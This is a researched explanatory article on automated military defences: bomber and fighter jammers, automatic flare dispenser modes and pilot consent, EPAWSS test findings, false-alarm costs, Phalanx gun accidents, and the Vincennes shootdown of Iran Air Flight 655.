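There is little public evidence of how well bomber jammers work in combat. The B-52 pilot Jim Bowles watched an SA-6 missile head for the aircraft over Iraq in 1991, according to an account carried by DVIDS, a US military news service. The account credits jamming with diverting the missile, but a crew can't see jamming work, and missiles also miss for other reasons. The table of Gulf War damage lists two B-52Gs as hit by radar-guided missiles on February 26. Enemy fire brought down no B-52s in that war, but that was partly because F-4Gs attacked Iraqi radars.

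By 2026 the Air Force had upgraded both systems but not replaced them. A ten-year, $947 million contract from 2021 covers improvements to the ALQ-172's performance and reliability. L3Harris (2024) announced that it had tested five of the nine upgraded units together on a flight over Texas, and a HigherGov notice records a September 2025 order for more units, worth at least $63.5 million. The ALQ-161A has had repeated hardware and software updates. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered another $44.1 million of transmitters and related parts for it, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Northrop Grumman picked to provide RF transmitter for electronic warfare (EW) system* (2026).

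The B-52's crew is also shrinking. Removing the gunner cut it from six to five. A programme called Quad Crew will move the electronic warfare controls and displays so that four people can fly the bomber, with the first aircraft due to be ready in early 2029, according to GAO's *B-52 Bomber* (2026). Unless the remaining crew have fewer other duties, they will have less time to check what the jammer has identified and how it has responded.

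## Missile warning and decoys on fighters

A fighter carries only one or two people, so the pilot who must check a missile warning is usually busy flying. Older procedures relied on the crew to spot missiles by eye. The U.S. Army's *TM 55-1510-222-10*, a manual for a fixed-wing aircraft, tells both pilots to scan the ground for missile launches and press a button to eject flares when they see one. Nobody can watch every direction at once, and a short-range missile may arrive within 5 seconds, so modern fighters carry missile sensors linked to decoy dispensers and jammers.

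### One missile, from launch to flare

Suppose someone fires a heat-seeking missile at a fighter from 3 km away and the missile averages 600 m/s, as in the earlier example. The missile homes on the engine's heat and emits no radar signal for a radar warning receiver to detect, so the fighter needs a missile warning system that detects the missile itself.

Some missile warning systems use ultraviolet sensors. The ozone layer absorbs the sun's shortest ultraviolet rays, so a missile's rocket exhaust stands out against a dark background. Infrared sensors can usually detect missiles from farther away, but sunlit clouds, fires and other aircraft's engines also give off infrared. A small radar on the fighter can measure the missile's distance and speed directly, but its transmissions may reveal the fighter's position.

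The computer then has to reject harmless sources, which it can do partly by how fast they brighten. Light weakens with the square of the distance, so a missile that closes from 3,000 m to 2,400 m in the first second looks about 56 per cent brighter, if its motor burns steadily. A bonfire 3,000 m ahead of a fighter flying at 250 m/s brightens by only 19 per cent in the same time. The tests in real systems are secret and certainly more elaborate.

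Once the system has declared a missile, a computer in the dispenser chooses the response. The U.S. Army's *TM 1-1520-240-10*, the manual for the Chinook helicopter, describes a "programmer" that receives the detection, works out what to release and sends firing commands to the flare dispensers. The programmer relies on a mission data file that specialists load beforehand.

A radar-guided missile often gives more warning, because a radar usually has to track the fighter before the launch. The fighter's receiver compares the radar's signal with a stored library, and the fighter can respond with jamming, chaff or a towed decoy. A towed decoy is a small transmitter on a cable behind the aircraft. It sends out a signal that resembles a strong radar echo, so the missile heads for it. Unlike chaff, which slows almost at once, the decoy keeps pace with the fighter.

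### Who consents to the release

The American AN/ALE-47 is one of the most widely used dispensers. BAE Systems, one of its makers, says on its page *ALE-47 Airborne Countermeasures Dispenser System* that more than 30 countries use it, and describes it as "so advanced, it thinks for itself". *ALE 47*, a brochure from another maker, Symetrics Industries, gives a more precise account. It divides the work into analysing the threat, selecting the response and consenting to the release, and states who does each part in each mode.

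The last column of this table applies those modes to the missile fired from 3 km, assuming that the alarm comes one second after launch and the dispenser needs a tenth of a second. The pilot takes half a second to consent in semi-automatic mode and 3 seconds to judge the threat and choose a response in manual mode.

| Mode | What the dispenser does | What the pilot does | Missile's distance when the flares leave |
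|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Releases the stored pattern that the pilot picks | Judges the threat, picks a pattern and orders its release | 0.5 km |
| Semi-automatic | Analyses the threat and picks a pattern | Consents to the release | 2.0 km |
| Automatic | Analyses the threat, picks a pattern and releases it | Nothing, but can switch the mode off | 2.3 km |

There is also a bypass mode, which lets the crew release decoys directly if the programmer fails.

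In semi-automatic mode, a pilot who is ready for the alarm delays the flares by only half a second. If a distracted pilot takes 2 seconds to consent, the missile is about 1.1 km away when the flares leave the aircraft. BAE Systems advertises that the automatic response "maximizes protection", and the arithmetic supports that claim for a single missile at short range.

Mode names don't mean the same thing on every aircraft. The semi-automatic mode in the brochure requires consent before releasing decoys, but in the U.S. Army manual for the Chinook, the "SEMI" setting releases them without any action by the crew.

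The TMS-DMS-CMS Usage Guide, a guide to the F-16's switches that appears to be for a flight simulator, describes how the pilot consents to the release of decoys. In semi-automatic mode, a recorded voice says "counter" at each threat, and each press of a switch releases one pattern of decoys. In automatic mode, one press covers every later threat until the pilot cancels it. Switching to manual mode doesn't cancel this consent, so releases resume at the next threat after the pilot returns to automatic, which could surprise a pilot who has forgotten the earlier press.

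Much therefore depends on what specialists load before the flight. According to the 53rd Wing's *36th EWS IRCM Software*, a US Air Force squadron can now test the F-16 dispenser's semi-automatic and automatic functions in a laboratory, so it can check mission data files in ways it previously couldn't.

### Four fighter suites

Newer fighters combine warning, jamming and decoys in one suite. The American F-15's suite, EPAWSS, replaces a separate radar warning receiver, jammer and decoy dispenser. The table also lists the F-35's AN/ASQ-239, the European Eurofighter's Praetorian and the French Rafale's SPECTRA. Equipment varies by aircraft version and country.

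| Aircraft | Suite | Main ways of detecting a threat | Main responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-15E and F-15EX | EPAWSS | Radar warning | Jamming, chaff and flares |
| F-35 | AN/ASQ-239 | Radar warning, with infrared cameras around the aircraft to detect missiles | Jamming and decoys |
| Eurofighter | Praetorian | Radar warning and a missile-detecting radar | Jamming, chaff, flares and towed decoys |
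| Rafale | SPECTRA | Radar warning, laser warning and infrared missile warning | Jamming, chaff and flares |

The Eurofighter's missile-detecting radar can measure how soon a missile will arrive, while the infrared sensors on the Rafale and F-35 can detect missiles without transmitting. Avoiding transmissions matters most for the F-35, whose design depends on being hard to detect.

A suite can also compare its sensors to raise confidence in an alarm. Suppose a radar warning receiver and an infrared sensor each give a false alarm every two hours, independently of each other. Their false alarms would occur within 5 seconds of each other only about once in 1,440 hours. A computer that waited for both sensors would release very few decoys by mistake, but it wouldn't respond to the heat-seeking missile in the example, because that missile's operator doesn't need a radar. A designer therefore can't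 safely require the sensors to agree for every threat.

Makers of all four suites advertise automatic protection. Official test findings are public mainly for the American ones, and even those rarely include numbers.

### What American testers found

The most complete public findings are in *F-15 Eagle Passive Active Warning Survivability System (EPAWSS)*, a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. The office judged EPAWSS effective under the conditions the test ranges could produce, but said its performance in modern combat was unknown.

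The tests took place in laboratories and in the air. In July 2023 the Air Force tried the jammer in California against two simulated threats that reacted to the jamming. In December, testers in Ohio checked the radar warning function against a realistic background of other signals. Between August 2023 and January 2024, F-15s with EPAWSS flew missions in Florida and Nevada against other American fighters playing the enemy.

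Testers could not tell from the flights how well the jamming worked, because the ranges lacked suitable copies of enemy radars and nobody had collected results without EPAWSS for comparison. If 8 out of 10 simulated missiles miss a fighter with its jammer on, but 7 out of 10 also miss with it off, the jammer makes little difference. Results from the ground and the air were also inconsistent, and DOT&E called the jamming only "potentially effective".

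BAE Systems, which makes EPAWSS, was less cautious in *Eagle Passive Active Warning Survivability System for F-15 aircraft completes operational testing* (2024), which described the same tests as validating "game-changing capabilities". The Air Force cleared EPAWSS for full-rate production in early 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared ‘Effective’*.

Later tests have not filled the gap. DOT&E's *F-15EX Eagle II* reports that the fighter took part in a large exercise in fiscal year 2025, but that observers found the exercise too unrealistic for its data to be used. F-35 testers used a simulator because open-air ranges could not provide enough threats at once, according to DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report*. *Raytheon completes review of new F/A-18 electronic warfare prototype* (Shepherd, 2025) reported that the US Navy planned to test prototypes of a new suite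 for its F/A-18 in fiscal year 2026.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a test in which two Apache helicopters flew with a new radar warning receiver and the Army recorded how long the pilots took to react to its alerts. Those measurements would help show how much time releasing decoys automatically saves, but DOT&E planned to put its assessment in a classified report. The annual report also mentions tests of new infrared missile warning sensors on the F-35, without giving results.

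### Laser jammers

A laser jammer turns towards an approaching heat-seeking missile and shines a beam into its sensor to disrupt its guidance. Air forces mostly fit these jammers to helicopters, transports and other large aircraft, which are slower than fighters and have more room for the equipment.

The US Navy's version responds automatically. According to DOT&E, when a sensor detects a missile, the processor alerts the crew and turns the laser towards the missile at the same time. A laser doesn't run out of cartridges or drop anything burning on the ground, so a false alarm does even less harm than it would with flares. The main risk is that the jammer will be pointing at a harmless source when a real missile arrives from another direction.

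A newer jammer for helicopters and slow aeroplanes, CIRCM, did well in laboratory, live-missile and operational tests. Defense Daily's *Army's CIRCM Operational Flight Tests 'Performing As Intended'* reports that it turned to where the warning system pointed and that its lasers jammed effectively. ExecutiveGov reported that another system, LAIRCM, performed poorly when deployed because of flaws in the software connecting its sensors to the rest of the system, and that the Army paused plans to install it on Black Hawk and Chinook helicopters.

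BAE Systems, which sold an earlier laser jammer called ATIRCM, credits it with protecting Chinooks that came under fire in combat from several shoulder-launched missiles. The company's account doesn't establish how many of the missiles would have missed anyway.

### What a false alarm costs

Fighter false-alarm rates are secret, so the best public evidence comes from helicopters, transports and a Norwegian calculation.

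Anything hot or bright can look like a missile to a sensor. DOT&E describes a trial of warning sensors on an Apache that included a changing background and flares, guns and rockets fired by the Apache and other helicopters. These are probably among the false-alarm triggers that worried the testers most. One aircraft's flares could also set off another's warning system. If each release had a 50% chance of triggering another, a single false alarm would lead to two releases on average.

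Wasted decoys can matter more than their price suggests. Hovland (2006), in *Optimisation of Flare and Chaff Programs*, modelled an aircraft with 30 flares that has, on average, a false alarm every two hours and a missile attack every 2,000 hours. Hovland chose these figures to illustrate the method, but thought they might resemble conditions in Iraq or Afghanistan. They imply about 1,000 false alarms for each real attack.

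In this model, releasing five flares at a time deceives a working missile 90 per cent of the time, and releasing all 30 at once always deceives it. But the enemy shoots down the aircraft on 0.145 per cent of five-hour flights when it releases all 30 at once, compared with 0.030 per cent when it releases five at a time. The larger release leads to more losses because the first false alarm empties the dispenser. At these rates, the aircraft then has no flares for about 63 per cent of the flight on average.

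Burning flares can also start fires. StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2005) reported that AN/ALE-47 dispensers, then on more than 5,000 American aircraft, sometimes released flares when there was no threat and nobody had ordered them. The Air Force worried that a flare released over Iraq could land on a house or an oil facility. A team traced the fault to a well-hidden software bug and corrected it first on C-130 transports. Better classification would not have prevented these releases, because no sensor had mistaken a harmless object for a missile.

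The fault seemed too rare to investigate until American aircraft began flying many more hours after 2001. If it occurred once in 10,000 flying hours and each of 5,000 aircraft flew 300 hours a year, there would be 150 unplanned releases a year. People living under a busy route could see several of these even though a crew might never see one.

A flare can also reveal an aircraft that nobody had noticed, especially at night. Switching on a jammer by mistake could do the same to a stealthy fighter. A pilot trying to stay hidden therefore has a reason to choose semi-automatic mode, even though it is slower.

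Repeated false alarms may teach crews to ignore real ones. The U.S. Army's *Aircraft survivability equipment saving lives in war* reports that the Army accelerated production of the Common Missile Warning System after a missile brought down a Chinook in November 2003. The system, which can release decoys automatically, had problems with false alarms soon after it was rushed into service. Between May and August 2005 the Army assessed changes meant to reduce them, and then adopted special software for aircraft on current operations, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. The Army official in charge of such equipment later said that the system had made pilots feel more secure. This is some evidence that pilots still trusted it, but it comes from the head of the programme and not from a survey of crews.

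Making a sensor less sensitive is an easy way to reduce false alarms, but it can cause missed missiles. In December 2003 and January 2004, several US Air Force aircraft came under fire near Baghdad and their warning systems gave no alarm, according to *'Smart' thinking* (Askew, 2006). Automatic decoy release did not help those crews because the warning systems had not detected a threat to trigger it.

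### Why the fighter doesn't shoot back by itself

A fighter's defensive suite may release flares within a tenth of a second of an alarm, but the same alarm normally doesn't launch a weapon, partly because a mistaken launch can do more harm than an unneeded release of flares. At Hovland's illustrative rates, an aircraft that fired a missile at every alarm would fire at something harmless every two hours. Few of those targets would be enemy launchers, and some could be other aircraft in the formation.

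An infrared or ultraviolet sensor gives only the direction of a bright source. That is enough to choose a flare pattern, but to fire back at the launcher, the pilot would need to know where it is, whose it is and whether civilians are nearby.

The need for speed doesn't justify firing automatically at the launcher either. An aircraft has to release flares within a second or two to protect itself, but destroying the launcher doesn't stop a heat-seeking missile already in flight. A pilot can therefore take 30 seconds to decide whether to fire back without increasing the danger from that missile. The case for automatic fire would be stronger for a small interceptor that could hit the incoming missile, as a ship's Phalanx gun does, but a false alarm would still send a live weapon into airspace that friendly aircraft might be using.

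EPAWSS jams radars, but it also identifies them and estimates their positions, and the pilot may fire based on that information. A wrong identification on the display could therefore lead the pilot to attack the wrong target.

### Learning to recognise unfamiliar radars

Suites that rely on a signal library can identify only the radars that people have entered in it, and updating the library takes time. DOT&E found that the software for building EPAWSS mission data files was hard to use and too slow to meet the Air Force's requirements. The squadron that used it reported 20 deficiencies.

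Engineers hope that machine learning can shorten this work by analysing an unfamiliar signal in flight and choosing a way to jam it, which they call "cognitive" electronic warfare. EPAWSS demonstrated this on two F-15EXs during the Northern Edge exercise in 2023, according to a company statement reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine. DOT&E's public findings contain no score for that ability. The radar warning test in Ohio used a mission data file that people had programmed, so it tested the conventional method.

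Recognising a new radar is harder than sorting known ones. A common kind of classifier gives each known type a score sᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

If three known radars score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. These add up to 100 per cent even if the signal comes from a fourth radar missing from the training examples. The program therefore needs a separate way to label a signal "unknown", and a way to choose a useful response to it.

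A convincing test would use radars kept out of the training data and compare the learned classifier with an ordinary library on the same signals. It would also need many harmless signals. If a fighter picks up 1,000 of them near a city and the classifier identifies 99 per cent correctly, it still reports 10 threats that don't exist. The Army flew its Apaches near Los Angeles to expose their new warning receiver to this kind of background, and a learned classifier needs the same kind of test.

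As of December 2026, no public operational test appears to show how often any fighter's machine-learning software correctly identifies unfamiliar radars. An air force could reasonably try such software for jamming, where a wrong label usually does little harm, before using its labels to help pilots choose targets.

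## Guns that fired at the wrong target

A gun that reacts to the wrong signal can kill people, while a jammer that makes the same mistake rarely hurts anyone. Between 1983 and 1996, five accidents with Phalanx guns killed two people and destroyed an aircraft. One happened in combat, three during exercises, and one while the ship was tied up in port. The gun's computer clearly picked a wrong target in only two of the five.

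### Wreckage from a good shot

On February 10, 1983, the frigate *Antrim* was practising with its Phalanx gun off the US East Coast. The gun's radar tracked an approaching target drone whose course and speed met the system's rules, as the crew intended. The gun hit the drone at close range. Wreckage bounced off the sea and struck the ship, the drone's leftover fuel started a fire, and a civilian instructor died.

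Public accounts don't include the gun's mode, but it matters little here because the crew meant to shoot at the drone, the computer classified it correctly, and the rounds hit. The danger came from hitting the drone so close to the ship.

The sea doesn't always stop wreckage, as *Antrim* showed. Suppose a gun hits a drone flying at 200 m/s, 10 m above the water. Ignoring air resistance, the wreckage hits the sea after 1.4 seconds and about 290 m, at an angle of only 4 degrees. A solid object can skip off water at that angle, as a flat stone does. A crew that calculated a safe distance from the fall alone would therefore underestimate it.

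Target drones are dangerous to ships even when nobody shoots at them. In 2013, one hit the cruiser *Chancellorsville* and did more than $30 million of damage to its computer room, according to Navy Times' *Cruiser sailors awarded for heroism after drone strike* (2015). The article calls this the most serious target drone accident since the one involving *Antrim* in 1983. It says only that a drone struck *Antrim* and doesn't mention the gun.

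One precaution is to fly the drone past the ship instead of straight at it. Phalanx can still treat a drone on a passing course as a threat, so the crew gets a useful test.

### A second burst at a falling drone

On October 13, 1989, the amphibious cargo ship *El Paso* fired its Phalanx at another drone off the East Coast. The gun hit it. As the drone fell towards the sea, the gun fired at it again, and rounds struck the bridge of the amphibious assault ship *Iwo Jima*, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer.

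The crew had authorised fire at the drone, but nobody appears to have ordered the second burst, which suggests that the gun was in automatic mode. The system made its mistake when it assessed the result of its first burst. A damaged drone may not vanish from the radar or change course abruptly enough for the computer to count it as destroyed. One that loses power 100 m above the sea at 200 m/s takes about 4.5 seconds to fall and can travel about 900 m before it hits the water. If it was heading for the ship before the hit, it is still approaching on a threatening course, fast enough to pass the speed test.

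In combat, firing again at a target that is losing height would often be right, because sea-skimming missiles descend on purpose and a crew can't assume that a descending one has been disabled. The rule becomes dangerous when a friendly ship lies beyond the target, because it doesn't account for where the rounds will go if they miss.

The gun also aims lower as its target falls, which can bring other ships into the line of fire. Suppose the gun is 15 m above the water, the drone is 1,500 m away, and the rounds average 900 m/s. If the drone is 100 m up, rounds that miss it are about 160 m above the sea at 3 km, well above a ship's masts. If the drone has fallen to 30 m, they are only about 18 m up at that distance, low enough to hit a large ship. These figures are only illustrative, because public accounts don't include the distance between *El Paso* and *Iwo Jima*.

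### Jarrett fires at Missouri's chaff

The only accident in combat happened off Kuwait on February 25, 1991. The Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, part of a later inquiry into Gulf War veterans' exposure to depleted uranium, gives the official American account. The battleship *Missouri* and other ships were shelling an Iraqi-held island when Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile. The British destroyer *Gloucester* shot it down. *Missouri* fired chaff as a decoy during the engagement.

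The frigate *Jarrett* was two to three miles off *Missouri*'s port side when its Phalanx, in automatic mode, fired a short burst at the chaff. *Missouri*'s former executive officer, the second-in-command, estimated that four rounds hit the ship. Most had lost so much energy that they only dented the metal, but one pierced a thin part of the bulkhead and passed through a guest cabin. Nobody was hurt.

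A person had put the gun in automatic mode, but nobody approved this target. It is also unclear how the chaff met the gun's targeting rules, because chaff slows almost at once to the speed of the wind. Even if the wind carried the cloud towards *Jarrett* at 10 m/s while the frigate steamed towards it at 15 m/s, they would close at only 25 m/s, half the speed of a slow attack drone. Either the crew had set a very low minimum speed, or the computer measured the cloud's speed wrongly. The Department of Defense attributes the burst to a malfunction, which fits a wrong measurement better, but gives no technical explanation.

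The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places the burst several hours later. In this version, the Silkworm attack came just before 5 a.m., and *Jarrett* did not fire because the missile was out of its gun's range. That afternoon, after *Gloucester* had left, another British destroyer, *Exeter*, saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned the other ships of a likely missile. *Missouri* fired chaff, which fell between the two ships, and *Jarrett*'s gun locked on to it.

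The official account carries more authority, and the table at the end of this section follows it. But The War Zone gives more detail about which ships were present, and the official inquiry was tracing exposure to uranium, so it had less need to establish the exact order of events. The two versions agree that the gun was in automatic mode and fired at chaff, but they differ on whether the ships faced a real missile at the time. If the afternoon version is right, a lookout's false alarm led one ship to release chaff, and another ship's gun fired at it.

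In either version, the accident complicates the case for releasing decoys on weak evidence, because an unnecessary decoy is much more dangerous if a nearby ship has a gun in automatic mode that might shoot at it.

### Other ships in the line of fire

*Missouri* was at more than twice the effective range of Phalanx, but rounds that miss their target keep flying until they hit something.

The stops that keep a gun from hitting its own ship are easy to set because the ship's structure never moves relative to the mounting. To avoid hitting another ship, which does move, the gun would need regular updates on that ship's position. The combat system on the gun's own ship usually has this information, but a mounting working by itself may not.

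Blocking fire towards one friendly ship would leave only a small gap in the defence. A ship 180 m long, seen from the side at 3 km, covers about 3.4 degrees of the horizon. A margin of 2 degrees on each side would widen the blocked sector to about 7.4 degrees, or 2 per cent of the full circle. Ten such ships could block about 20 per cent, and a missile might come from any of those directions. A captain could reasonably accept that gap in an exercise, where no real missile is coming, and refuse it in a battle.

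### Two rounds left in the gun

In May 1994, the Phalanx gun on the cruiser *Lake Erie* accidentally fired two live rounds over Hawaii while the ship was berthed in Pearl Harbor. Sailors were testing the gun's firing circuit during routine maintenance, and the Phalanx had not detected a target.

The Navy found that the gun fired because two petty officers had left two rounds in it after a test firing at sea on March 23 and then failed to follow the maintenance procedure in port, according to *Pearl Harbor gunfire elicits Navy probe* (Kakesako, 2001). The Navy reduced both in rank and later reinstated one.

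The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Preliminary Notification of Event or Unusual Occurrence PNO-II-94-025* (1994) puts the accident at about 1:30 p.m. on May 5. Kakesako gives May 4, but the commission wrote its notice the day after the accident, so its date is probably right. The Navy notified the commission because each round contained 70 grams of depleted uranium. The Navy believed both rounds had landed in an uninhabited area near the town of Aiea. Searchers never found them, and there were no reports of injury or damage.

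The useful precaution was to check for leftover ammunition before starting the test. Phalanx guns of that period fired 50 rounds a second, so two rounds would leave the barrels within a few hundredths of a second, too quickly for anyone supervising the test to stop them.

The same kind of accident happens with ordinary weapons. In 2001, a weapon carried by a security guard from the carrier *Nimitz* went off in Pearl Harbor and apparently sent a bullet across a busy public road. Kakesako recalled the *Lake Erie* case in an article about the incident.

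### Yugiri shoots down the aircraft towing its target

On June 4, 1996, the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* was taking part in a multinational exercise about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. A US Navy A-6E attack aircraft flew towards its left side at 700 feet (210 m) and 340 knots (175 m/s), towing a target made to show up well on radar. According to The War Zone, the exercise tested how quickly the crew could identify the aircraft, then find and engage the target behind it. The ship's Phalanx hit the aircraft instead. Its engines caught fire and its hydraulics failed. Both airmen ejected, and *Yugiri*'s crew pulled them from the water. The pilot needed surgery for cuts to the face, and the other man had only scrapes.

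A Japanese navy official at first said mechanical trouble in the gun might have caused the accident, according to The Seattle Times' *Japanese Navy Shoots Down U.S. Military Jet By Mistake* (1996). The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported that Japanese defence officials also said the gun was supposed to be programmed so that it couldn't shoot the aircraft. The two navies suspended live firing while they investigated.

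Aviation Week's *Friendly-Fire Probe Continues* reported that Japan's naval chief blamed the accident on crew error and ruled out mechanical failure. In October Japan's Defense Agency published its finding, which The Virginian-Pilot summarised in *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The gunnery officer had given the order to fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and the captain had failed to notice the mistake. This finding deserves more weight than the first suspicion because it came after months of investigation and blamed the agency's own officers, when a fault in an American-made gun would have been less embarrassing.

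The officer got the timing wrong, and the length of the tow cable determined how many seconds separated the aircraft from the target. American officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, which at 175 m/s is about 23 seconds. The Aviation Safety Network's user-edited *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173* (2009) gives 5.5 to 6 km, or 31 to 34 seconds. A Japanese official said the cable was only about 100 m long, which would make the gap 0.6 seconds.

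The longer figures are more believable. The Seattle Times noted that aircraft tow such targets up to three miles behind them. An officer also couldn't have timed an order to fit a gap of 0.6 seconds. If the cable had been that short, the plan for the exercise would have been at fault, and a finding that the officer fired too early would make no sense.

The finding explains why the gun was free to fire, but not why it aimed at the aircraft. The gun may have selected the aircraft from the start, or it may have found the target first and then followed the cable forward. Selecting the aircraft would have fit the gun's rules, because the A-6 was approaching, could have turned to hit the ship, and was flying at a plausible speed for a missile. It would also have reached the ship well before the target did, so a computer that ranked objects by urgency would have put it first.

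Published reports don't specify whether the gun was in automatic or semi-automatic mode. If it was in automatic mode, the order to fire let it shoot at whatever the computer ranked first. The order would have been hard to reverse because, according to The Virginian-Pilot, the gun could fire two seconds after detecting a target. If it was in semi-automatic mode, a person approved the shot without checking which object the gun was pointing at. Either way, the officer could have prevented the accident by waiting for the aircraft to pass, and a gun that could recognise a friendly aircraft might have prevented it too.

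### The accidents by cause

This table leaves out the missiles that the crews of *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* fired at the wrong aircraft after misreading what their equipment showed them. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) covers the *Gettysburg* investigation. The table also leaves out the US Army's Patriot, a land-based missile system that has shot down friendly aircraft.

The *El Paso* and *Jarrett* accidents appear twice because each had two necessary causes: the gun fired at something harmless, and a friendly ship was in its line of fire.

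| Cause | Accident | What happened | Error of automation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification rule | *El Paso*, 1989 | The gun treated a falling drone as a continuing threat | Yes |
| Classification rule | *Jarrett*, 1991 | The gun treated chaff as a threat | Yes |
| Line of fire | *El Paso*, 1989 | Rounds hit *Iwo Jima*, killing an officer | Partly: the rules ignored what lay beyond the target |
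| Line of fire | *Jarrett*, 1991 | Rounds hit *Missouri*, causing slight damage | Partly, for the same reason |
| Debris | *Antrim*, 1983 | Wreckage from a drone hit the ship, killing an instructor | No |
| Maintenance | *Lake Erie*, 1994 | Sailors left two rounds in the gun before a test | No |
| Human order | *Yugiri*, 1996 | An officer ordered fire too early, and the gun shot down an A-6 | Mainly no, but the gun may have chosen the aircraft |

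The count of two covers incidents in which the machine judged an object wrongly and no person had chosen to shoot at it at that moment. A definition limited to equipment that departed from its design might include only *Jarrett*, since *El Paso*'s gun seems to have followed its rules. A definition based mainly on whether the gun could recognise a friendly aircraft would add *Yugiri*. None of these definitions makes *Antrim* or *Lake Erie* an error of automation.

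### Why there is no accident rate

The public record doesn't provide the complete count of accidents needed to calculate a rate. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *U.S. Navy Surface Ship Accidents Since World War II* is an official list of accidents that killed people or destroyed ships. It omits both the death on *Antrim* and the 1989 death on *Iwo Jima*, although it includes a steam accident that killed ten people on *Iwo Jima* a year later. Its stated exclusions include single sailors lost overboard and many accidents on aircraft carriers, but neither explains these two omissions. If an official list can omit fatal accidents, a burst that fell harmlessly into the sea could easily have gone unreported.

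The error rate also depends on how long the guns spent in automatic mode, which navies don't publish. If 300 guns were in service for 13 years, they would total about 34 million hours. Two classification errors would then mean one in every 170,000 hours if the guns spent 1 per cent of that time in automatic mode, but one in every 1,700 hours if they spent 0.01 per cent. Knowing the hours still wouldn't be enough to judge how error-prone the guns are, because a gun scanning an empty sea has far fewer chances to make a mistake than one surrounded by friendly ships, aircraft and chaff.

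The dates of the five accidents also don't show that the guns became safer after 1996. Navies upgraded Phalanx, but they may also have used automatic mode less, changed how they ran exercises or reported fewer accidents. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need records of every burst, including those that hit nothing, that list the gun's mode and the ships and aircraft nearby.

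## Crews that misread the automated picture

A crew can also shoot at the wrong aircraft even when a person has chosen the target and every weapon works as designed. On July 3, 1988, the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 climbing out of Bandar Abbas in Iran, and killed all 290 people on board. In December 2024, the crew of another Aegis cruiser, *Gettysburg*, fired at two American fighters returning to their carrier. Both crews believed they were about to come under attack. The *Vincennes* crew misread accurate data about the airliner, while the *Gettysburg* crew trusted failing equipment.

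### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The fullest official account of the *Vincennes* shootdown is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Aegis had taped the engagement, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators could compare the crew's memories with the equipment's measurements.

*Vincennes* was part of an American force protecting tankers in the Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate *Stark* in 1987, American captains operated under revised rules that did not require them to wait for an attacker to shoot first. Shortly before July 3, Iran moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the air force. Intelligence reports also warned of an attack over the July 4 weekend.

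That morning Iranian gunboats fired at the ship's helicopter. *Vincennes* opened fire on the boats at 06:43 GMT, four minutes before Flight 655 took off, and kept firing until 07:03. The ranges and altitudes below come from the tapes and the ship's radio warnings.

| Time (GMT) | Distance from *Vincennes* | Altitude | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles | Just after take-off | Aegis detects the airliner, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
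| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 ft | The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 ft | The ship sends its first warning, on a military frequency |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | The supervisor reports a military IFF reply, and the crew label the track an F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | The ship tells its commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
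| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 ft | The captain decides not to fire yet |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft | The frigate *Sides* sends the last warning on the civil distress frequency |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 ft | The captain turns the firing key, and two missiles leave the ship |
| 06:54 | 8 | 13,500 ft | The first missile hits |

The captain, Will Rogers, first heard of a possible air threat about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before deciding to fire, and spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. At 06:50 one of the ship's two large guns jammed. The ship then turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats, and the turn threw books and loose equipment onto the floor of the combat information centre.

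An American diplomat recalls in ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) that "we" had not expected a passenger aircraft in that area. The ship's crew had less reason to be surprised, because they had an airline schedule that listed Flight 655. But the airliner left 27 minutes late, and the supervisor who checked the schedule evidently did not match the flight to the track.

### A reply from another aircraft

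From take-off until the missile hit, the airliner's transponder replied in Mode 3, which both civil and military aircraft use, with the code 6760. Aegis stored no other IFF reply with the airliner's track. But at 06:50 the identification supervisor reported a reply in Mode 2, which is for military aircraft, with the code 1100. The crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code, so after the report they quickly identified the unknown aircraft as an F-14.

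The supervisor probably saw a reply from a different aircraft. The reply appeared on a separate IFF control panel, which accepted replies only from around a chosen distance. A radio signal takes about 580 microseconds to travel 47 nautical miles and back, but only 420 microseconds for 34 nautical miles, so equipment can separate the two by their timing. The chosen distance did not follow the aircraft. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds without moving the setting, so the panel kept accepting replies from around the airfield as the airliner flew towards the ship.

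A parked aircraft 87 km away would normally be far below the horizon, which was about 28 km away for a low object in the earlier example. But weather that morning had created a duct, a layer of air that traps radio waves near the surface and carries them farther. The investigators confirmed the ducting. They never identified the aircraft that replied, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

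Another crew member, the tactical information coordinator, queried the airliner's transponder again after the Mode 2 report and received only a Mode 3 reply, which should have weakened the case for an F-14. The crew kept the F-14 label even when an officer who saw the track slowly climbing jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge the remark.

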